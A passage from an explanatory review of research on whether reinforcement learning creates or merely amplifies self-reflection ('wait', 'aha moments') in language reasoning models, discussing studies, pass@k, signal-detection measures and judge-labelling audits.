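"Wait," evidently helps these models by getting them to acknowledge an error, a connection Essential AI calls causal. Essential AI chose the endings but not which responses acknowledged an error, so the models might have done so mainly on easy questions. But then accuracy should have been higher after these acknowledgements than after the forced one, and it was about the same.

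### Hidden states before RL

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B with a base model on MATH-500. The distilled model reflected in almost all of its responses, while the base model reflected in 0.6%, or about 3 of 500. In one of these, the base model wrote "Reconsider" at the start of step 8 in a numbered list.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the base model the start of a trace from the distilled model, cut off just before a "wait". The base model produced its own reflection in 18.6% of cases. They describe this as a latent capacity for reflection that emerges in pretraining.

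But the inserted text also introduces a style. One of the sample traces begins "Okay, so I need to", and a base model continuing in that style might write "wait" without having detected an error. To separate imitation from error detection, researchers could cut the same traces at ordinary sentence endings and measure how often the base model writes "wait" there.

Their next experiment, on hidden states, includes a comparison of this kind. They compared the state at the token just before a "wait", often a full stop, with states at the same kind of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. This partly provides the control that the HSIC studies lacked, since it separates "wait" from other sentence openings. In a two-dimensional map of one middle layer, the reflective and non-reflective states formed separate groups in both models.

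The base model's states differ between places where "wait" is a likely continuation and places where it isn't. Next-token prediction requires roughly this of any model trained on enough conversational text. The map doesn't show whether the base model has detected an error, or whether its states contain information about the correct answer. UMAP, the method that produced the map, can also exaggerate the gaps between groups.

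Zhu and colleagues name the base model as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but according to DeepSeek's supplement, the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. If Zhu and colleagues did use the general model, some of the difference between 0.6% and almost 100% could come from the choice of base model.

### What the starting model contributes

If reflection is useful, base models that already do more of it should improve more under RL. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. They found that a model's initial tendency towards these behaviours was crucial to how much it improved under RL.

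Gandhi and colleagues also took models that lacked the behaviours and fine-tuned them on a few examples before RL. These models then improved significantly. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between existing models because the researchers added the behaviours themselves. They conclude that the behaviours are a cause of improvement under RL, and they expect the useful behaviours to differ between tasks.

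Liu and colleagues ran a related experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that is weak at mathematics. They applied the same kind of RL to the original and to two versions with additional pretraining. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With more mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With mathematical text, then questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

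The extra text may have taught the model facts and methods as well as habits of checking, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of reflection. It does show that pretraining affects how much RL can improve a model.

The model in the last row had almost no correct answers before RL and the best score afterwards, so it must have had abilities that the first test missed. Liu and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 38.2% when given the bare question and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. If 0.0% were the baseline, the measured gain from RL would include restoring performance that the template had disrupted.

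### Distilled models and instruct models

Yang and colleagues studied "aha moments" by comparing four of DeepSeek's distilled models, which have up to 14 billion parameters, to instruct models from the Qwen and Llama families. Instruct models are trained to follow instructions, so they are easier to compare on set questions than base models. But the distilled models had no RL and didn't start from their instruct counterparts, so the comparison can't show what RL adds to a base model.

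The models solved number puzzles and logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Distilled models often began sentences with "Wait", "Hmm", "Alright" or "Okay", while instruct models preferred words like "First", "Determine" and "According". To measure the balance, Yang and colleagues added up the probabilities of human-sounding openers (*P*_A) and plain reasoning openers (*P*_R) at the start of each sentence:

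$$\text{RASM} = \log\frac{P_A + \epsilon}{P_R + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If the human-sounding openers have a total probability of 60% and the reasoning openers 20%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score above zero means the human-sounding openers are more likely. The average score rose with difficulty in both kinds of model, but it went above zero only in the distilled models.

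Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the aha moment is more than a matter of style. But the score measures only opening words, and they chose the word lists by looking at how the two groups of models differed. The result is better evidence that harder puzzles lead even instruct models to use more conversational language.

On the puzzles, distilled models were less likely to switch languages or repeat the same line of reasoning, though they repeated strings of words more often on easy ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the aha moment protects models from such failures. But DeepSeek's training traces differ from instruct data in many other ways, including their length.

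They also claim that distilled models separate easy from hard puzzles in their early layers and do so less clearly in later ones. Their measure of separation, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1, with values near zero indicating overlapping groups. All the scores they quote lie between −0.045 and 0.011, so the puzzles were hardly separated even in the early layers.

### "Base models already reflect, so RL only surfaces it"

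The case against DeepSeek's account has three premises:

1. Base models re-examine their work before any RL.
2. They do the same thing that R1-Zero does after RL.
3. If a model already shows a behaviour, RL can only make it more frequent.

The first premise is well supported. Liu and colleagues found reflection in R1-Zero's base model, and Essential AI found it in early pretraining checkpoints. RL therefore very likely did not create reflection from nothing.

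The second is less secure. Both models may write "let me check", but R1-Zero's responses are about eight times as long, and it may re-examine its work at length or return to an earlier step in ways that its base model rarely does. Essential AI's results suggest that admitting an error and fixing it develop at different rates, so finding that a base model admits errors doesn't show that it can also fix them.

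The biggest problem is the word "only" in the third premise. Suppose a base model reflects in one response out of a thousand. DeepSeek sampled 512 responses per training step, so a reflecting response would appear about once every two steps. If reflecting responses were right more often than other responses to the same question, training would make them more common. If the rate were one in ten billion, reflection would probably never have appeared in the run's roughly 5 million responses, so RL could not have reinforced it.

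Finding a trace of the behaviour in the base model therefore tells us where RL started, and little about how much RL contributed.

It matters when the model reflects, too. Here are invented rates of re-checking for a base model and two possible results of RL:

| Model | After a wrong step | After a correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| After RL, version A | 20% | 20% |
| After RL, version B | 40% | 2% |

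"Surfacing" fairly describes version A, which does what the base model did, only more often. Version B has learned to re-check mainly when something is wrong, which no one could have predicted from the base model's rates. If half of all steps were wrong, the two versions would re-check about equally often, so we couldn't distinguish them by counting reflections.

Much of the evidence also comes from prompted reflection. Zhu and colleagues' base model reflected in 18.6% of cases when given another model's trace and in 0.6% without one. In Essential AI's tests, every question came with a wrong solution, and most also came with a "Wait,". When a model solves a new problem, nothing prompts it to look for an error. Finding an error when prompted is only part of the skill of self-correction, and RL might supply the rest.

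Finally, a base model may have learned to reflect from text that other reasoning systems, or people, produced while working through problems. DeepSeek acknowledges in its supplement that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data included a significant volume of reasoning traces. It says this exposure lets the model generate plausible solutions, and RL can then identify and improve the good ones. This explanation is closer to "surfacing" than DeepSeek's remarks about autonomous development suggest. The traces can't have come from o1, because the base model's data ended in July 2024, before o1 was released.

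The Qwen2.5 models are an even less neutral starting point. Liu and colleagues found that the models answered every question without a template, as a chat model would, and suspect that the developers pretrained them on questions joined to answers. Reflection in such a model predates RL, but may come from something close to fine-tuning. OLMo-2 is a better test because its developers publish so much about it, and Essential AI was surprised by how much reflection it found after training on ordinary web text.

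### Can RL add a new ability?

Even if RL only made reflection more frequent, the model might still solve problems that its base model couldn't. A useful definition of "couldn't" has to limit the number of attempts, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A base model sampled without restrictions could therefore, in principle, write any solution, including all of R1-Zero's.

Researchers usually use pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then for that problem

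$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them at large *k*.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

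| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After RL, the model solves the first problem much more reliably but can no longer solve the second. Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of the RL-trained models they tested come from the base model and are limited by it. They find that distillation, by contrast, can bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher and expand what a model can do.

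Guessing is also more likely to succeed when *k* is large. A model that guesses at random from the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Guessing matters less for code, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

As further evidence, Yue and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's reasoning. Perplexity is low when text is predictable on average, and they infer that the base model could already have sampled this reasoning. But an average can hide a few unlikely, decisive words. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 990 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other ten, perhaps the turns to a new approach, a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 1.19, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, but the base model would produce all ten unlikely tokens only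 about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

Longer training might also change the result, since a run that is too short could miss new abilities. R1-Zero, for example, used "wait" only occasionally until about step 8,000, so a researcher who had stopped at step 3,000 would have reported that RL doesn't produce the word.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL can give a model reasoning abilities its base model lacks if training follows a curriculum. This is plausible because practice on easier problems may raise a model's success rate on harder ones until some attempts succeed and GRPO has something to reinforce. The limit Yue and colleagues found may therefore apply only to the training runs they examined, not to RL in general.

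Even if an RL-trained model solves problems that its base model can't, that wouldn't show that the "aha moment" is responsible, because the gain might come from better algebra or from choosing a good method at the start. To credit reflection, researchers would need to find problems that only the RL-trained model can solve, and show that it stops solving them when prevented from re-examining its work.

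## What reinforcement learning does to the word "wait"

After DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero, other teams looked for signs of reflection in their own zero-RL runs. In 2025, two of them reported increases, but they counted very different things.

### Counting words and counting behaviours

In *SRPO* (2025), the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese company Kuaishou trained Qwen2.5-32B with a modified version of GRPO. The team counted a response as an "aha response" if it contained an expression of rechecking ("recheck", "double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe", "aha") or exploration ("another way", "hold on"). These responses became more common during training, which the team takes as evidence that the model developed self-verification.

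The count could have risen without more uses of "wait", because "but" and "maybe" are in the same group. The count also rises with response length. If every stretch of 100 tokens has a 5% chance of containing one of the expressions, a 500-token response has a 23% chance of counting as an aha response, and a 3,000-token response has a 79% chance. Responses did get longer in this run, so some of the increase was to be expected even if the model used these expressions no more often per sentence.

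In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider keywords such as "wait" only weakly related to reflection. They ran zero-RL on ten base models and had GPT-4o label the responses for backtracking, verification, enumeration and subgoal setting. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and enumeration became three to four times as common. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed because they already showed these behaviours.

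In one example, the trained Mistral model substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. It doesn't use "wait", which seems to be typical. Kou and colleagues found only 7 matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the released version of this model. Some were in garbled text, and the few genuine ones were all "But wait!" after the final answer. The two teams used different problems, but if GPT-4o's labels are roughly right, the model learned to check its work while hardly ever using the word. The absence of "wait" is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't reflect.

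### Large gains without the word

Kou and colleagues tracked the use of "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted the word in responses to MATH-500 problems and treated it as absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens.

They examined 18 zero-RL runs from bases that lacked the word. In 17 of them it stayed absent, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. (By their printed scores, 42.9 is the median of those 17 runs, and the median of all 18 is 41.4.) These are some of their results, together with models that had other kinds of training:

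| Model | Training | MATH-500, before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
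| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

High accuracy on these problems doesn't require the word "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B started from the same base model and ended with similar scores, but the first used "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. At its usual rate, the distilled model would use it about 7,700 times in the same amount of text.

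Liu and colleagues found with a related model that an unsuitable prompt template can inflate the gain from reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% with the template used for Open-Reasoner-Zero but 50.4% with another. A zero-RL run starting from 50.4% still reached 83.8%, and its outputs never included "wait".

In their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, Kou and colleagues found no rise in the reflective phrases "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check" to replace "wait". The trained models used almost none of the reflective openers on their list except "however". Kou and colleagues treat "however" as a mere connective, but it was one of DeepSeek's ten reflective words. The result is therefore firm for "wait", but whether it holds for reflective language in general depends on which words count as reflective.

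Fourteen of the 18 runs started from Qwen2.5 models, three from Qwen3 models and one from a Mistral model, so they are not 18 independent tests. Kou and colleagues also excluded released models whose published accuracy they could not reproduce, a rule they added after seeing some low scores. The exclusions don't affect the conclusion, since "wait" didn't become more common in any of the excluded models.

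### The exception

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only zero-RL model that learned to use "wait". Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open a self-correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." In repeated tests with other sampling settings and seeds, the rate ranged from 0.14 to 0.37, always above the threshold.

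Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit of writing "wait" was latent in the base model. Qwen3's developers report a late pretraining stage with more reasoning and synthetic data, but it's unclear whether this included reasoning traces. The other Qwen3 runs give some support to the idea. The same recipe on Qwen3-14B raised the rate from 0 to 0.04, just under the threshold. In another run on Qwen3-4B, the rate rose to 0.08 and fell back to 0.03. The finding that the word is completely absent therefore applies mainly to Qwen2.5.

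### Where models get the word

OLMo-3, the successor to the OLMo-2 models that Essential AI studied, has public checkpoints from every stage of training. During pretraining, its rate of "wait" never exceeded 0.04 per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training, which included reasoning traces, and 4.94 by the end of base training, before any RL. Someone who started measuring at the finished base model and found a further increase could easily have credited RL with introducing the word.

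A panel of annotators with PhD-level training looked at 27 uses of "wait" from after mid-training and judged 15 of them to be reflection. The jump is evidence that mid-training as a whole made the word more common. It doesn't show that the traces were responsible, because Kou and colleagues didn't remove them and repeat the training.

Fine-tuning on traces has the same effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned on traces from bases without the word, 13 adopted it. The other, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, prefers "but" and "perhaps" and writes "wait" about 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. It counts as a non-adopter only because the threshold here is 0.5, ten times the one for the zero-RL runs. A consistent threshold makes the contrast sharper:

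| Threshold per 1,000 tokens | Zero-RL models that write "wait" | Fine-tuned models that write "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 of 18 | 14 of 14 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 18 | 13 of 14 |

### Why RL favours what is already there

A small model of training shows why RL might multiply a common habit and miss a rare one. Suppose a model uses "wait" in a share *q* of its responses to a question, and that a single logit ℓ controls this share. Let *a* be its accuracy when it uses the word and *b* its accuracy when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is *J* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and the basic form of RL changes ℓ in proportion to

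$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell} = q(1-q)(a-b)$$

If the word appears in 10% of responses, the factor *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.09. If it appears in one response in 100,000, the factor is 0.00001, so the update is 9,000 times smaller. A rare but useful word would stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, which resembles the late spike in R1-Zero. If responses with the word are less accurate than the others (*a* < *b*), training makes the word increasingly rare. GRPO rescales these updates, and a real network has no separate logit for each habit, so the formula is only a guide to the direction of change.

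If "wait" happens to be common in responses that succeed for other reasons, *a* is still greater than *b*, and RL will make the word more common. Kou and colleagues also cite a study by Shao and colleagues in which RL amplified a base model's existing behaviours even with spurious rewards. An increase in a word's frequency under RL therefore doesn't prove that the word is useful.

RL may still do more than redistribute existing behaviour. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when allowed many attempts per problem. But Zeng and colleagues found that their trained Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 for up to 128 attempts. They conclude that RL improved the model's fundamental reasoning and didn't just rerank its answers.

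*Ring-Zero* reports something in between. In its trillion-parameter model, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. The paper calls these phases "discovery" and "sharpening".

Both results may again include restored performance. Zeng and colleagues describe base models that don't follow the format or don't stop after the answer, and fixing these failures would raise the score at any number of attempts. *Ring-Zero* itself says RL can't go beyond the knowledge acquired in pretraining.

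### Multiplying an inherited word

Kou and colleagues tested two released zero-RL recipes on base models that already used the word "wait", and both made it more frequent. In OLMo-3, the rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to 17 at step 1,900 and ended at about 12. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, it rose by a third.

The size of the increase depends heavily on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, the final OLMo-3 model wrote 76.5 "waits" per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for its base model, and 29% of its responses hit the length limit. Some of these responses were probably stuck in loops.

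The way the model used "wait" also changed after RL. The share written with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, chains like "Wait, wait" became almost twice as common per use, and sentences that began with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem that the model solved both before and after RL, its "waits" increased from 10 to 36 in traces of similar length. The base model had written "Wait, is that correct?" After RL, the model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right, so an increase in "waits" can include more that contribute nothing to the solution.

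RL doesn't always make "wait" more frequent, even when it starts from the same base model. Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO. After 400 steps, the released run had raised the rate of "wait" by 58%, while theirs had lowered it by 19%, or by 7% counting only finished responses. Their version had no KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, and adding a small one gave an inconclusive result. The recipes also differ in other ways, so we don't know which difference matters.

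RL after fine-tuning has equally mixed effects. Kou and colleagues emphasise that it barely changed the rate in OLMo-3 (3.9 to 4.5 in the 7B model and 4.5 to 4.2 in the 32B one). But the rate rose from 3.77 to 6.65 in MiMo, a larger increase than in the zero-RL run from the same base, and from 1.56 to 2.58 in Microsoft's Phi-4.

### Erasing a planted word

To test the effect of RL more directly, Kou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". This raised the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. They then ran their GRPO recipe for 400 steps. The trained model didn't write "wait" once in about 3 million tokens, and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

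Shorter responses could explain this. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so RL strongly favored shorter ones. The average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. If "wait" was most common in the long responses, it would have disappeared with them.

Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Among finished responses, the rate still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. They say this rules out length as the cause. It makes length a much less likely explanation, but 23% of the fine-tuned responses still hit the higher limit, so some pressure to be brief remained.

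A second comparison suggests that part of the effect isn't specific to "wait". The original experiment also tested the neutral opener "Next," planted in place of "wait", and RL removed 88% of it.

The planted "wait" probably contributed little to the reasoning. Kou and colleagues chose traces that used it only to open sentences, and made matched versions in which they replaced or deleted it. If a word doesn't lead to useful corrections, keeping it brings no extra reward during RL. The experiment shows that RL can remove a habit learned in fine-tuning while accuracy improves, but this result may not apply to a "wait" that reliably introduces a re-check.

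### A more sensitive alarm that goes off more easily

A rising count doesn't show whether the model has become better at using "wait" after errors. To test this, Kou and colleagues took the correct opening steps of a solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is how often it appeared after an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it appeared without one.

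They combined the two rates using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people detect faint signals:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the alarm separates errors from correct steps. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence of an error it takes to set off the alarm.

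For OLMo-3 after RL, *z*(73.7%) is 0.63 and *z*(25.4%) is −0.66, so *d*′ is about 1.29:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Suppose each step has a suspicion score, and "wait" appears when the score passes a threshold. Scores for correct steps follow a normal curve centred on 0, and scores for wrong steps follow the same curve centred on *d*′. In this model, RL moved the centre for wrong steps from 0.77 to 1.29 and lowered the threshold from 0.85 to 0.66.

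Moving only the centre would have raised the hit rate to 67% without changing the false alarm rate. Lowering only the threshold would have given a hit rate of 54% and a false alarm rate of 25.4%. Most of the extra hits therefore come from better detection, and all of the extra false alarms come from the lower threshold.

Both changes make sense for a method that rewards only final answers. Missing an error can forfeit the whole reward, while an idle re-check only uses extra tokens, so a low threshold is advantageous. GRPO also rewards every "wait" in a successful trace, idle or not. Better detection could increase the reward because a "wait" after a real mistake is more likely to turn a failure into a success. This account is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because it measures only the outcome.

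RL makes "wait" slightly better evidence of an error. If one step in ten is wrong, the chance that a step followed by "wait" contains an error is 21% for the base model and 24% after RL. Roughly three out of four steps followed by "wait" would still be correct after RL.

"Wait" became a more accurate sign of errors, which counts against Kou and colleagues' prediction that it would lose its link to them. It also counts against the view that RL only brings out behaviour the model already had. But the result comes from a single training run and covers only planted arithmetic errors. When RL followed fine-tuning, accuracy changed much less. For reflective words as a group, *d*′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7B model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32B model.

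### When a language model labels the revisions

Counting words misses reflection in other words, so many researchers have a language model label the behaviour, as Zeng and colleagues did. Kou and colleagues checked this practice on 60 sentences written by OLMo-3 before and during RL. Their expert panel labelled the sentences blind, and they weighted the results to estimate how common revisions were overall:

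| Who labelled | Revisions, base | Revisions, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The Qwen judge got the direction of change wrong, although its agreement with the panel was respectable (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It labeled many of the base model's sentences as revisions when the panel did not. When real revisions are rare, even a modest rate of such mistakes can produce more false revisions than real ones. If 1.3% of sentences are revisions and the judge flags all of them plus a quarter of the rest, it will report about 26%.

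Sixty sentences is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the panel's second figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The audit also didn't include GPT-4o, so it doesn't refute the rise from almost 0% to 50% in Mistral-Small-24B. Still, the audit is a reason to get some human labels before relying on that rise.

The same problem undermines another experiment, in which Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," or "Next," after correct steps. According to the Qwen judge, "Wait," led to more revisions than "Next," by 6.7 percentage points in the OLMo-3 base model and 15.3 points after RL, which would mean that RL had strengthened the model's response to the word. But on these passages the judge detected only 27% of the revisions that the panel found, and Kou and colleagues regard the test as inconclusive.

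### Larger runs

Kou and colleagues tested zero-RL only up to 32 billion parameters and mainly on mathematics. The histories are also observational. Models with and without "wait" also differ in their data and training recipes, and most of the released series are single runs.

Two larger runs may be exceptions. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "wait" became common only late in training, but the base model had already learned from reasoning traces. RL may therefore have amplified a habit too rare to notice, as it did on a smaller scale in the General-Reasoner case. Training time could also matter, since Kou and colleagues ran their experiments for only 400 steps.

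*Ring-Zero* claims that self-verification emerged spontaneously in its trillion-parameter model. The 104-billion-parameter version needed a hand-designed reward to encourage self-verification and structured formatting, but the larger one didn't. One of its traces contains the line "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here."

Scale may well make such behaviour easier to bring out. But the paper suggests that the model's chatty phrases come from internet forums and other human writing in its pretraining data, so they would be inherited too. To tell whether this run contradicts the pattern in smaller models, researchers would need to count "wait" in the outputs of its starting model, Ling-2.5-1T-Base, using the same problems and prompts as after RL.

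## Whether a change of mind in the trace improves the answer

A "wait" that follows an error helps only if the model then fixes the error. In a genuine correction, the model writes a wrong answer in the trace, reconsiders it, and gets the right final answer as a result. The first "Wait" in the pencil trace looks like a genuine correction, since the answer changes from 45 to 55, while the second only confirms 55. A model can also reconsider a right answer and replace it with a wrong one.

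Here are invented counts for 1,000 traces in which a model gives an answer and then reconsiders it:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | 700 | 15 |
| **First answer wrong** | 40 | 245 |

Reconsidering corrects 40 wrong answers and changes 15 right ones to wrong, which raises accuracy from 71.5% to 74%. The 40 corrections are only 4% of all traces, but they are 14% of the 285 traces whose first answer was wrong. A model whose first answers are mostly right will make few corrections, however well it checks its work.

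### Re-checks after a first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, made this comparison with real traces from eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They had gpt-oss-120b mark every line in each trace that offered an answer to the problem, right or wrong, and counted everything after the first answer as reflection. Human annotators accepted about 94% of the answers they checked.

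More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed it from wrong to right. These percentages are shares of all pairs of consecutive answers, so a trace in which the model corrects its answer once and then confirms the new one four times adds one correction and four confirmations.

Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, while reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens. Based on the reported scores, the final answers had 7% to 19% fewer errors than the first answers.

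The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. This is the gain from first to final answer, in points, for four of the models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Olympiad Bench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.2 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.4 | +2.9 | +1.2 | +7.6 | +5.2 |
| Magistral-Small | +0.4 | +2.5 | +0.3 | +8.6 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +4.2 | +3.2 |

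Reflection brings small gains on AIME and larger ones on MATH-500, even though MATH-500 is much easier. This may partly be because answers on MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench, unlike those on AIME, can be fractions or formulas, so some "corrections" there may only restate a right answer in a form that the grading program accepts.

Kang and colleagues also tested what happens without the reflection. They trained a small classifier to recognise the first answer in a trace and stopped Qwen3-8B there. Stopping there cut token use by 30% and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% they had measured for first answers in full traces. The text after the first answer therefore causes most or all of the accuracy gain. The drop, which they call modest, amounts to about a quarter more wrong answers.

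Their count leaves out any correction that comes before the first complete answer. If a model writes that 3 × 24 is 62, changes it to 72 and then subtracts 17, its first answer is 55, which counts as correct on the first try. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 9,232 tokens before its first answer and 3,450 after it, so a great deal of reconsidering could happen before the first answer.

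### What training on more reflection improves

Kang and colleagues tested what models learn from re-checks. They collected correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and cut copies of each trace at the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version, using 28 million tokens each time.

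Models trained on the longest version of Qwen3-8B's traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which corrections contributed 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on re-checks improves a model's first answer by exposing it to several routes to the same result.

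They also varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction, from none to all. Raising the share didn't teach the models to correct themselves. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model and between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model, with no upward trend. One possible reason is that a trace with a correction also contains the mistake, and fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate both.

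RL had a similar effect. In one 7B model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1. In a 32B model, it raised them by 4.6 and 0.3. Kou and colleagues found that RL made OLMo-3 better at writing "wait" after a planted error. That is compatible with these results because they planted the errors partway through a solution, where a repair would count as part of the first answer.

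### Shifts anywhere in the trace

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of mind at any point in the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, and collected more than a million traces from checkpoints along the way. The 1.5B model worked on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. The larger models worked only on MATH-500.

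A trace was counted as containing a shift if it had an expression such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judged that the model had materially revised its earlier idea. Doubtful cases were counted as having no shift.

Shifts occurred in only 6.3% of traces. The 1.5B model was right in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of traces without one. This comparison is misleading because, according to the printed figures, 83% of the shifts were on Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

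The results for MATH-500 are more informative. The last column comes from a regression that compares traces for the same problem:

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −8.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −5.3 points |

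Holding the problem fixed removes more than half of the gap in every model, so much of the gap exists because shifts are more common on harder problems. Some gap remains, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than a mechanism for self-correction.

But such a gap would appear even if shifts only helped. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one problem and half of them go wrong. It reconsiders 100 of the wrong attempts and corrects 30. It also reconsiders 10 of the right ones, and all 10 stay right. Traces with a shift are then right 36% of the time (40 of 110), and the others 55% of the time (490 of 890). Shifts look harmful because the model reconsiders mainly when an attempt has gone wrong. The same may have happened in Liu and colleagues' comparison of R1-Zero's responses.

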